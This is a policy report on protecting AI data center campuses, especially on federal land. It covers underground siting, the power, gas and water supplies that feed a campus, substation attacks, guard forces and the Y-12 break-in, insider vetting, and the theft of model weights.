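Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, with halls commonly estimated to lie 80 to 90 meters down. On June 22, 2025, US B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on it. Each bomb weighs about 13,600 kilograms and can penetrate deep into earth or rock before it explodes. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters four days later that the bombers had aimed at two ventilation shafts.

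Officials disagreed about the damage. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, suggested that the strikes had set the nuclear program back by only a few months. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. These estimates cover the whole program, and inspectors could not enter Fordow to check the damage there.

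Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working. Centrifuges spin very fast and break easily when shaken, so they could have failed even if the halls did not collapse. Computers are sturdier, but a strong shock could still break coolant pipes, connectors and circuit boards. Builders can mount racks on springs or dampers to reduce the shock that reaches the equipment.

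Iran's underground halls were too deep for ordinary bombs to reach, so the United States had to use its largest conventional bomb and the only bomber equipped to drop it in combat. No US rival is known to have a similar weapon that it could deliver to Tennessee or Idaho. A deep US campus would therefore probably force an enemy to attack the surface equipment or use nuclear weapons.

Attacking the surface equipment might be enough to stop an underground data center. A company that sells computing or is in the middle of a training run loses much of what it wanted to protect as soon as the campus stops, whereas Iran could accept a shutdown at Fordow as long as it kept its uranium and its knowledge of enrichment. Burial is more useful if the owner mainly wants to save the chips and restart later, and can replace the cooling plant quickly.

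### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a very wide area. The fast part of the pulse induces voltages in cables and circuits. A slower part drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the transformers at their ends.

Rock weakens the fast part of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but power cables and metal pipes can carry it into a bunker. The usual protection is a continuous metal enclosure around the electronics, with filters or surge protection on every cable that enters. Optical fiber is easier to bring in because it does not conduct electricity. The owner can also add such an enclosure to a building above ground, and doing so is cheapest during construction. This protection is probably a low priority for a commercial campus, since the attack would require a nuclear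 weapon and could also disable the grid and many customers' systems.

### Building time and new chips

Burial would probably delay a campus by years. Abilene took around two years to build on the surface, while Jurong's first phase took about seven from groundbreaking to opening. Work could go faster in good rock, especially in an existing mine, and some crews could build the surface plant while others dug. But geologists would first have to find suitable rock with enough power and water nearby, and tunneling crews often hit conditions that surveys missed. Speed is one of the main purposes of the federal land programs, and deep burial would work against it.

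The delay also makes the design harder. Nvidia releases new AI chips about once a year, so an owner who started digging today would install chips that engineers had not yet designed. Racks are also drawing more power. Nvidia has announced a rack that would draw up to 600 kilowatts, several times as much as its current standard rack. More powerful racks would need less floor space for the same computing, but the owner might have to replace pipes and power cables embedded in the rock.

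Owners replace chips every few years, and each rack weighs more than a tonne. If workers could move 40 racks a day through an access tunnel, replacing 10,000 racks would take 250 working days. A surface campus can spread this work across the loading docks of many buildings. Larger tunnels and spare pipe routes would make replacement easier underground, but the owner would have to pay for them before knowing what the next racks would need.

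## Electricity, water and network lines outside the building

An attacker can shut down an AI data center campus without attacking the campus itself, because its electricity, gas, water and data usually cross many kilometers of land that the owner does not control. Building on federal land changes little about this. Tenants at Edwards, Idaho and Oak Ridge have to arrange their own connections, and a base's fences and patrols protect only a small part of the lines' length.

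On-site generation can keep a campus running when the grid fails. But a gas plant still depends on its pipeline, and an attack on the campus could hit the plant too. Companies can also build their own power plants on private land, as at Abilene.

### Where each supply comes from

| Supply | Source | What stops without it | What can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Distant power stations, through high-voltage lines and substations | Everything, once backup runs out | Batteries, diesel generators, an on-site power plant |
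| Natural gas | A pipeline, with compressors that keep up the pressure | Gas turbines at the campus | A grid connection, or stored fuel if the turbines can burn it |
| Water | A city utility, wells or a river | Cooling towers | Tanks, or coolers that use only air |
| Data | Fiber routes to other cities | Service to users; training across several sites | A second, separate route |

Fiber is usually the quickest to restore, since crews can often splice a cut cable within a day. A training run on a single campus can continue in the meantime if its data is already there.

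Water matters most to campuses that cool by evaporation. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that the largest facilities use up to 5 million gallons (19,000 cubic meters) a day. It also says that most water systems serving big data center clusters are city utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff, which makes them easier to hack. A one-day reserve for a gigawatt campus would be about 35,000 cubic meters, or 14 Olympic swimming pools. Air-only coolers don't need this water but use more electricity.

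### Two substation attacks

In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. They put it out of service for a month and caused $15 million in damage, according to WUNC's *Moore County attack shows U.S. electric grid's 'Achilles' heel'* (2022). Customers did not lose power because the utility rerouted electricity around the site.

In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and 45,000 customers lost power, according to a briefing memo published by the U.S. Congress (2023). The utility, Duke Energy, told WUNC that it couldn't usefully reroute power because of the damage and the layout of the local grid. Restoring service took about five days because crews had to replace equipment and few spares were available, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Duke told the U.S. Congress (2023) that repairs cost $4.55 million and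 that it would spend $535 million over four years on substation security across six states.

The Congressional Research Service (2023) found that the Moore County substations and four substations near Tacoma, Washington, had little physical security. Two men allegedly attacked the Tacoma substations three weeks after the Moore County attack as part of a burglary scheme, cutting power to about 30,000 customers.

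Even with a second line, a gigawatt campus could fare worse than Metcalf's customers did, because the surrounding grid might not have a spare gigawatt to send. A remote campus with only one substation would be in much the same position as Moore County. Neither attack involved federal land, but a base's guards would not have protected a substation outside the base.

### How long a new transformer takes

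Both utilities restored their substations far sooner than a factory could have delivered a large new transformer. Moore County's were local substations with smaller equipment, and at Metcalf crews could probably repair much of what the gunmen had hit. If an attack destroyed a campus's main transformers and the owner had no spares, the wait could be years:

- Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, reports a Johns Hopkins University finding that waits have grown from about six months to more than two years since 2022.
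- A mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that power plants use.
- Analysts at PwC put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026).

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and even his estimate means an outage of a year or more.

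New factories should help. Siemens Energy expects to start production in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy is building a larger plant in Virginia for 2028. But the Johns Hopkins researchers forecast a transformer shortfall of nearly 15 percent by 2030 if electricity demand grows quickly. They expect data centers to cause up to two-thirds of all grid equipment shortages.

Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply 80 percent of US power transformers in 2025. A war that disrupted shipping could therefore lengthen the wait for a replacement when attacks were most likely. Keeping a spare in storage avoids that wait, and concrete shelters like Ukraine's reduce the chance that the owner will need one.

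### How long backup fuel lasts

A campus's batteries usually last only a few minutes, so in a longer outage it relies on its diesel generators. The Uptime Institute's rating standard calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store enough to run for one to three days before they depend on deliveries.

Diesel deliveries can keep an ordinary data center's backup generators running, but they are much harder to sustain for a one-gigawatt campus. Diesel generators burn about 270 liters per megawatt-hour, so the campus would need about 6,500 cubic meters a day, or more than 200 tanker truckloads. In a regional blackout, it would compete with hospitals and water plants for that fuel.

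Some AI campuses have much less backup. Microsoft said in 2025 that grid power at its Fairwater site in Atlanta was reliable enough to run its AI chips without on-site generators or backup batteries. Omitting this equipment saves money and construction time, but a grid failure would stop the chips at once.

### What a sudden stop does to a training run

During training, the computers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the other data they need to resume. If the power fails, the company loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, which is on average half the interval between saves, and the time it takes to restart.

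Suppose a training run on 100,000 chips saves its progress every 30 minutes and takes an hour to restart. A sudden stop would lose an average of 1.25 hours, or 125,000 chip-hours, in addition to the outage itself. At $3 per chip-hour, that is $375,000, a small loss for a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a few minutes of battery power could reduce the loss, because the computers could save once more before shutting down.

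Companies already plan for frequent interruptions. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty equipment. It still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

The length of the outage matters much more. Five days without power, as in Moore County, would idle the same 100,000 chips and lose 12 million chip-hours, worth $36 million. If a transformer took two years to replace, the company would have to continue the run elsewhere, which requires spare chips and a checkpoint stored away from the campus. Repeated short outages, one every ten hours, would also waste about an eighth of the run, even if the power came back immediately each time.

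Customers who use a finished model are affected immediately. Saved progress does not help them, so the company has to move their work to another campus or leave them without service.

### Why the programs want power plants on site

The federal programs favor on-site generation mainly because electricity is scarce. The American Security Project calls limited power the biggest constraint on building data centers. Officials also want to avoid raising other customers' bills, and the Army wants a reliable supply for its bases.

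The Army's rules have become stricter. In the June round, power plants had to supply the host base if a grid outage lasted more than four hours and keep its critical operations going for at least 14 days (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*). In normal times, the developer would sell the electricity to other customers. In September, the Army conditionally chose three developers for projects, including nuclear power, at six bases (Patel, 2026, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*).

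J News Network reports that the November round excludes data centers without a power plant, keeps the 14-day requirement, and gives the plant only one hour to restore power to the base.

The Army's 14-day requirement covers the base but not the data center. A 50-megawatt base could run for two weeks on about 4,500 cubic meters of diesel, which would fit in a few large tanks, while a gigawatt campus would need about 91,000 cubic meters. A developer could therefore meet the requirement with stored fuel and still have to shut down the data center. A tenant's lease should specify who gets the power if the plant can supply only part of the demand.

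Savannah River's planned two gigawatts of generation would be more than its one-gigawatt data center needs, and the National Nuclear Security Administration expects the project to make more power available to the grid. The extra capacity would also let the campus keep running after losing 30 percent of its generation, even if cooling and other overhead raised its demand to 1.4 gigawatts.

### What on-site generation leaves exposed

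A gas plant makes a data center depend on a pipeline instead of power lines. Pipelines are mostly underground, so they are sheltered from weather and harder to damage than overhead lines, but their compressor stations are above ground. Hackers are also a threat. The American Security Project counts 13 gas pipeline operators among the victims of one Chinese campaign.

Gas and electricity can also fail together. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, some gas wells and compressors lost electricity while power plants were running short of gas, so each problem made the other worse.

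Storing enough gas is hard at this scale. Two gigawatts of efficient gas plants at full output would burn about 15,000 cubic meters of liquefied gas a day, so a two-week supply would be more than most liquefied-gas tanker ships carry. Turbines that can also burn diesel would help for a day or two, but they would soon need the same steady truck deliveries of fuel as backup generators.

On-site plants also need step-up transformers, because most large generators produce electricity at a lower voltage than transmission lines use. These transformers had the longest average wait in the Wood Mackenzie survey. If the plant and the grid supply the campus through the same substation, losing that substation cuts off both.

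A campus with both a grid connection and its own power plant is much less likely to lose all power by accident. If each supply is out 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are out together only 0.01 percent of the time, or less than an hour a year. But an attacker can target both, and a plant beside the computer halls is within reach of the same group of drones. Placing the plant farther away makes this harder but requires a longer power line to the halls. Several small plants would also be harder to disable than one large one, though each would need protection.

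#### From gas to nuclear power

Moving from gas to a reactor, as planned at Savannah River, would avoid the pipeline problem. Most US reactors run for 18 months to two years between refuelings, so a short interruption in fuel deliveries would not stop them. But a reactor shuts down for weeks to refuel, and the campus would then need power from another reactor, a gas plant or the grid.

Reactors also have their own security requirements. Commercial nuclear plants in the United States must have armed guards, barriers and screened staff, and a reactor on Energy Department or Army land would need protection suited to its design and fuel. The reactor's guards would be responsible for the reactor and its nuclear material, so a data center next door would still need its own security. The data center's construction crews and visitors could also make the guards' work harder.

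Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. Most existing plants use electricity from the grid to cool it, with diesel generators as backup, and many cannot keep running if they lose their grid connection. Developers are designing some small reactors to cool themselves without outside power and to run independently of the grid, which would suit a campus better.

### When data centers drop off the grid

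Large data centers can endanger the grid that supplies them. A fault on a high-voltage line, such as one caused by lightning, can lower the voltage for a fraction of a second. Data centers may respond by switching to batteries or generators to protect the computers. If many do this at once, power plants suddenly produce more electricity than customers are using, which can destabilize the grid.

In July 2024, dozens of data centers in northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid together. In 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, compared the effect to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* adds that Texas had similar events of 100 to 400 megawatts. Planning studies had not predicted the load losses that NERC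 has examined since 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

NERC issued its highest level of alert on May 4, 2026. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some events more than 1,000 megawatts of demand disappeared within seconds, faster than grid operators could respond. A single one of the largest campuses now being built could cause a loss of that size. At its planned size, Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would draw more power than the total demand lost in the Virginia event.

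The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), recommends seven actions for utilities, including modeling how data centers react to faults, testing them before they open, installing recording equipment and setting up direct contact with their operators. Utilities should also work with owners to keep data centers connected through brief voltage dips when the equipment can tolerate it. Grid companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for not taking the actions. Binding standards would need approval from federal energy regulators, according to Latitude Media's *NERC sounds the alarm that data centers risk overtaxing the grid*.

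The alert also covers data centers with their own power plants, because on-site generation does not remove the risk if the campus stays connected to the grid. If the plant fails, the campus may suddenly draw a gigawatt from the grid. If the computers stop, the plant's excess power may flow onto the grid until the plant's controls reduce its output. An attack that stopped one campus could disrupt power for its neighbors, including the base that the plant is meant to protect.

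## Guards, intruders and insiders

Physical attacks on data centers in the United States are more likely to come from US residents than from agents of a foreign state, according to the American Security Project. Guards can stop many intruders. A data center on federal land can also have stronger trespass laws and better-trained police. But government guards protect government property, and a private tenant can count on them only if its lease provides for it.

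Insiders are harder to stop than intruders because they already have permission to enter. The government closely vets and supervises people who handle secrets or nuclear weapons, and a company could apply similar rules to its most sensitive jobs. Applying them to every builder and researcher would cause long delays and exclude many skilled people.

### Three kinds of guard force

| | Commercial guards | Energy Department protective force | Military police |
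|---|---|---|---|
| Powers over trespassers | Can order them to leave on the owner's behalf; usually have only a private citizen's power of arrest | Can arrest without a warrant for certain federal crimes | Can detain civilians on a base and hand them over to civilian authorities |
| Deadly force | Generally only against a threat of death or serious injury | Also to stop theft or sabotage of nuclear weapons or weapons-usable material | Also to protect certain designated military assets |
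| Training | Varies by state: 40 hours in California, no statewide license in Idaho | Federal medical, fitness and firearms standards | About 20 weeks for Army military police, including basic training |
| Response time | Depends on the contract; police may take longer | Not public | Not public |
| Protects a private tenant? | Yes | Only by agreement | Only by agreement, though patrols may help |

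Energy Department guards usually work for contractors, but the Atomic Energy Act lets them carry guns and make arrests while protecting government property. Their extra power to use deadly force covers nuclear material, not AI chips or model weights. If the department agreed to guard a tenant's campus, it would have to settle which of these powers applied there.

Trespass penalties can be higher on federal land. Entering a fenced and posted Energy Department site without permission is punishable by up to a year in prison, and entering a military base for an unlawful purpose by up to six months. These laws may not cover a leased parcel if the government no longer controls who enters it. A tenant also needs to know which police would respond, because on some federal land the state has given up its criminal jurisdiction, and county officers may need an agreement with the federal government before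 they can make arrests.

### Planning for a defined attack

For nuclear sites, the government defines the attack that guards must be able to defeat. This definition, called a design basis threat, covers the attackers' numbers, weapons, vehicles and skills, and any help they have from inside. The Energy Department keeps its version secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial reactors, publishes an outline of its version but not the numbers. Reactor owners must prepare for attackers who have military training, are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. They must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

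The site then has to detect the attackers, delay them and get guards into position before they reach their target. Suppose intruders need four minutes to get from the outer fence to a vital building, and guards need three minutes to reach it. The guards arrive with a minute to spare if they leave as soon as the fence alarm sounds, but a minute late if they first spend two minutes deciding whether the alarm is real. The site could fix this with a better camera, another barrier or more guards.

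Inspectors test the plan in exercises in which a trained team plays the attackers. Commercial reactors must go through one at least every three years.

Reactor owners do not have to defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign military. A data center standard could divide responsibility in the same way, with the owner handling intruders and the government handling missiles. No federal agency appears to have published a design basis threat for AI data centers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), owners choose their own physical protections, although some former officials and industry insiders think companies should perhaps bring their security closer to that of nuclear plants.

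### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. It had armed guards, several fences and a security budget of about $150 million for 2012. Before dawn on July 28 that year, three peace activists cut through three fences, defaced the uranium storage building and beat on its wall with a hammer. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Michael Walli and Megan Rice, who was an 82-year-old nun.

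The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how guards responded badly to the alarms when protesters broke in. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another broke site policy by checking with a movable camera, and failed to notice the protesters in the picture. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance, because crews often turned up at night without warning.

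The first officer to reach the protesters stayed in his vehicle, taking a phone call. He told investigators that he noticed them only when they walked up and surrendered. Even then he did not draw his weapon or stop them from taking things out of their backpacks, and a supervisor had to secure the scene.

The inspector general traced these failures to problems that managers had known about or could have found:

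- Maintenance workers were busy installing new security equipment, so repairs to the old equipment fell behind.
- Managers relied on guards to make up for broken equipment while also cutting patrols.
- One company ran the alarms and cameras, and another employed the guards.
- Federal officials believed they could not order repairs as long as the contractor had a stopgap in place.

After the break-in, the site repaired most of its critical equipment, reduced false alarms and began adding barriers around the building. The government put the guards under the company that ran the rest of the site and told that company to explain why it should not lose its contract. The guard contractor dropped a plan to cut 70 jobs. Officials temporarily suspended nuclear operations.

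The contractor fired the guard who responded, Kirk Garland, who had worked at nuclear weapons sites for 30 years. The watchdog group POGO called him a scapegoat in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, arguing that he was the one who had apprehended the protesters. The inspector general's account supports placing some of the blame on Garland, but not all of it.

During the follow-up inspection, the day before a written test for the guards, an inspector found a copy of the test in the patrol vehicle of the guard force official escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12 National* (2012) confirms that the leak included the answers. Inspectors had to rewrite the test. In 2004, the same office found that two guards had seen computer simulations of a security exercise in advance, and heard of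 similar misconduct going back to the mid-1980s. Independent exercises can show whether guards are ready only if the guards do not see the material beforehand.

A data center campus could easily repeat some of these mistakes. Maintenance contractors come and go at all hours, false alarms are common, and the company that runs the cameras may not employ the guards. The consequences could also be worse. The protesters at Y-12 still had a strong building between them and the uranium, but intruders who got through a campus fence would already be close to the outdoor transformers and chillers.

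### The threat in 2026

Publicly known attacks on US data center equipment have been few and mostly small. On June 21, 2026, a man allegedly entered a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplied a data center but belonged to the local utility. Corrado (2026), in *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*, reports that he was trying to put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker when the bomb exploded. The explosion and fire caused nearly $148,000 in damage. Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, adds that the man was burned and called 911. Neither report gives a motive. His trial is due in March 2027.

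The American Security Project writes that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, but gives no dates or places. It adds that owners rarely report intrusions because the law generally doesn't require them to, so the true number could be higher than the number reported.

More serious attacks have occurred abroad. Demonstrators in Nepal burned a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group. In Germany, the far-left Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure since 2011, according to ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague. Its 2024 attack stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days and cost several hundred million euros, by Tesla's estimate. The attackers burned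 a power pylon outside the factory grounds, so they did not have to get past the guards.

Local officials have also become targets. In April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had supported a data center. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that the attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers." *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against other officials and arrests of residents at public meetings.

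Better security at campuses may push some of this violence elsewhere. Terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage told the Miami Herald that as companies protect executives and buildings, attackers may turn to local officials, who have no guards and whose home addresses are public. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns of a similar shift toward substations, water systems and contractors. But The Soufan Center (2026) found that most of the violent rhetoric it surveyed was still about attacking data centers.

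#### Official warnings and their critics

Police sometimes warn of a threat because they are worried, without knowing of a plot. In December 2025, an intelligence center in the Philadelphia police department warned that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026), the analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat to the region and no specific information about planned attacks.

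Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The bulletin's evidence included a post about wanting to "burn down" data centers, but also a Facebook meme and references to the science fiction novel *Dune*. Analysts listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a warning sign, although the First Amendment protects speech and protest. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, accused the police of demonizing community opposition. A police spokesman replied that such reports do not treat lawful speech as criminal.

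The bulletin was part of a wider effort. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centers. The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking more narrowly for a specific target, scouting, the ability to attack and steps toward an attack. This would give guards more useful warnings than a count of angry posts.

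Industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would expand information sharing between companies and federal police. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) cites sources who expect the main effect to be more surveillance of AI's critics. The American Security Project supports this designation for AI data centers, partly because it would allow reporting rules suited to the industry. Congress could require companies to report break-ins without giving them more information about protesters.

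#### More demand for guards

In a 2026 survey by the data center association AFCOM, 61 percent of professionals called physical security a leading threat, up from 40 percent in 2024, according to the American Security Project. A senior executive at Salute, which supplies guards and other services to data centers, told Bloomberg Government in April that he had seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security. Some owners have bought robot guard dogs, and some are building their own substations.

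Companies are also hiring their own security staff. *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing* (2026) cites a planning job at the cloud company CoreWeave with a base salary of $143,000 to $191,000, and an Amazon job in Oregon that pays $24 to $42 an hour to manage guard contractors. Total industry spending on guards is not public.

### Soldiers and the National Guard

The existing proposals for military-grade security do not settle who would provide it. The on-site response team that Aschenbrenner proposes could consist of soldiers or contractors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute uses both ports and air bases as models, but troops guard air bases, while port police and private guards provide much of the security at commercial ports.

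The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Military police can still guard a base and detain people there because they are protecting the military's own people, property and operations. That justification is weaker at a commercial campus outside the base fence. Soldiers could perhaps stand watch there, but regularly searching and arresting civilians for the tenant's benefit could break the law.

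The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops for law enforcement in a rebellion or when violence prevents officials from enforcing the law, so it would be a poor basis for permanently guarding a data center. Presidents have also claimed an inherent power to protect federal property and functions with troops, but the limits of that power are disputed, and a tenant's building is not federal property.

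The National Guard is more flexible because the Posse Comitatus Act applies to its members only after the president calls them into federal service. Under a governor's command, they can have police powers if state law allows it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governors posted Guard soldiers at airports and some nuclear power plants. A governor could also post them at a data center during an emergency, on private or federal land. A permanent post would be harder to justify because most Guard members have civilian jobs and the state may need them for floods and fires.

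### How vetting and supervision work

No federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for everyone with access to an AI data center, according to the American Security Project. Cloud services for federal agencies must meet security rules, but those rules don't cover many commercial customers. The government uses several methods to reduce insider risk in its own sensitive work.

A security clearance is an official decision that a person can be trusted with classified information. Investigators look into the person's criminal record, finances, drug use and foreign ties, and interview people who know them. These checks can find past problems but cannot reliably predict whether someone will later decide to steal. In 2007, the government charged Roy Oakley, a contractor's laborer who held a clearance, with trying to sell uranium enrichment parts from the K-25 site in Oak Ridge.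 The buyer was an undercover FBI agent, and Oakley went to prison.

Under continuous vetting, computers keep checking the arrest, credit, travel and other records of people with clearances and alert officials to new problems. Older rules often left five or ten years between investigations. In 2013, a contractor with a Secret clearance and a valid pass entered the Washington Navy Yard and killed 12 people. Police had told the Navy a month earlier that he was hearing voices, but he kept his clearance. The shooting helped persuade the government to adopt continuous vetting.

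Record checks cannot show everything people do at work. The Pentagon had enrolled its cleared workforce in continuous vetting by late 2021, but Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and failed to stop him.

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program goes further for people who work with nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons-usable material. They need a high-level clearance and must pass yearly medical and psychological reviews and random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who has doubts about someone can remove them from sensitive work right away. Agents who transport nuclear weapons are in the program, yet in 2010 the department's inspector general reported 16 alcohol-related incidents over three years in their office. Two occurred during missions,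 while the agents were stopped overnight.

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for a sensitive task, so that each can notice and report what the other does. After Edward Snowden copied secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency announced in 2013 such a rule for some computer administrators. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully applied the rule in its data centers and had not consistently locked its server racks. The rule can't protect against two people who collude, and it fails if one of them stops paying attention.

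Limits on access reduce what a single insider can reach. A technician who replaces cooling pumps does not need to enter the computer halls alone, and most engineers do not need to copy model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account over about a year. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Stricter limits on copying might have stopped him sooner, and a fingerprint or face check at the door would have made it harder for a colleague to use his badge.

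### Vetting thousands of workers

A large campus can have several thousand construction workers on site at once, many of them employed by subcontractors and there for only a few weeks. Checking identity and criminal records is practical on that scale, but it takes care. The Energy Department inspector general's *Security Access Controls at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2005) found that 16 foreign construction workers had used false documents to enter Y-12 on several occasions. They reached a leased facility there, which makes the case especially relevant to campuses on leased federal land.

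Stricter checks would also exclude many harmless people. Suppose five of 5,000 workers intend to cause harm, and a check catches 80 percent of such people but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would catch four of the five, miss one, and flag about 100 harmless workers, whom the campus would have to replace or investigate further.

Full clearances would be much slower. In early 2025, a Top Secret clearance took around eight months on average. Waiting for clearances before starting work would add about a third to Abilene's two-year construction time. A developer could start some applications while designing the campus, but subcontractors often do not know that early whom they will send. There are also too few cleared electricians and pipefitters to build many campuses at once.

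Builders can plant devices that threaten a site's security long after they leave. In the 1980s, the United States found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. It later removed the top floors and had American workers rebuild them, and diplomats did not move in until 2000. A data center owner could reduce this risk by buying and installing the most sensitive equipment separately, photographing wiring before workers cover it, and inspecting each hall before any model weights arrive. This would be cheaper than getting security clearances for every builder, but inspectors could miss a well-hidden device.

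Once a campus is running, it has far fewer workers, so the owner can be stricter. It could require continuous vetting for those who enter computer halls, and a two-person rule for those who handle storage devices or change security settings. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time workers, allowing for shifts and leave, and a two-person rule raises that to about ten. Applying the rule to every repair would be expensive and could lengthen outages when few staff are available.

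A company cannot use every method the government uses to screen workers. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, with some exceptions for national security work. Employers also generally cannot reject citizens, permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status unless a law or government contract requires it. A federal lease might be able to include such a requirement, but that alone would not make it wise to apply it to every job.

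### Researchers born abroad

Companies would lose the most talent among AI researchers. In 2022, well over half of the leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in another country. Those who have become US citizens can apply for clearances, although foreign relatives may slow the process. Noncitizens generally cannot get clearances, so requiring them for all research on advanced models would force companies to move or dismiss many noncitizen researchers, some of whom might then work for a foreign rival.

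Suspicion can also drive people away without catching spies. In 2021, the Justice Department charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born US citizen and engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China. It dropped the case a year later and soon afterward ended the China Initiative, the program behind the prosecution, partly because of complaints that the program treated people of Chinese descent unfairly.

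Companies have a security reason to check researchers closely, because foreign governments can threaten a researcher's relatives and a few employees may be able to copy model weights. But place of birth is a poor predictor of who will steal, since Oakley and Teixeira were both Americans.

Most researchers do not need to enter a data center. They can send experiments to its computers from an office and get the results without being able to copy the weights. A company could then reserve the strictest vetting for the small group that can override that restriction. This would let most foreign-born researchers keep working, though experiments that require direct access to the weights would become slower.

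## Cyberattack and theft of models

Putting a data center on a military base instead of private land does little to protect it from hackers abroad. They can still attack it through its suppliers or through the tenant's network, which connects to offices, cloud customers and suppliers far from the base.

The most valuable models would be much harder to steal from a campus designed from the start to keep them on an isolated network. This is the best security argument for purpose-built government facilities. However, most of the protection would come from the building and the way people work in it. Isolation also makes it hard to serve customers or do research quickly.

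### How the network extends past the fence

An AI data center has to exchange data with the outside world. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a gateway that receives customers' requests and passes them to the computers. Storage systems fetch training data from other organizations, and administrators log in to manage the machines. A company may also train one model at several sites, as Microsoft does over dedicated long-distance fiber.

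A stolen password can be as useful for stealing a model from a data center on Edwards Air Force Base as from one in Abilene. Model weights may also be stored off the campus. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and models, a specialist said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become rarer.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, since a company may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it. Leading AI companies have had other breaches, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems.

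### Stealing weights over the network

A thief has to find a copy of the model's weights, gain read access to it and move it out. Checkpoints, which a company saves during training, make a copy easier to find. FAI points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and that existing security standards do not cover checkpoints well enough.

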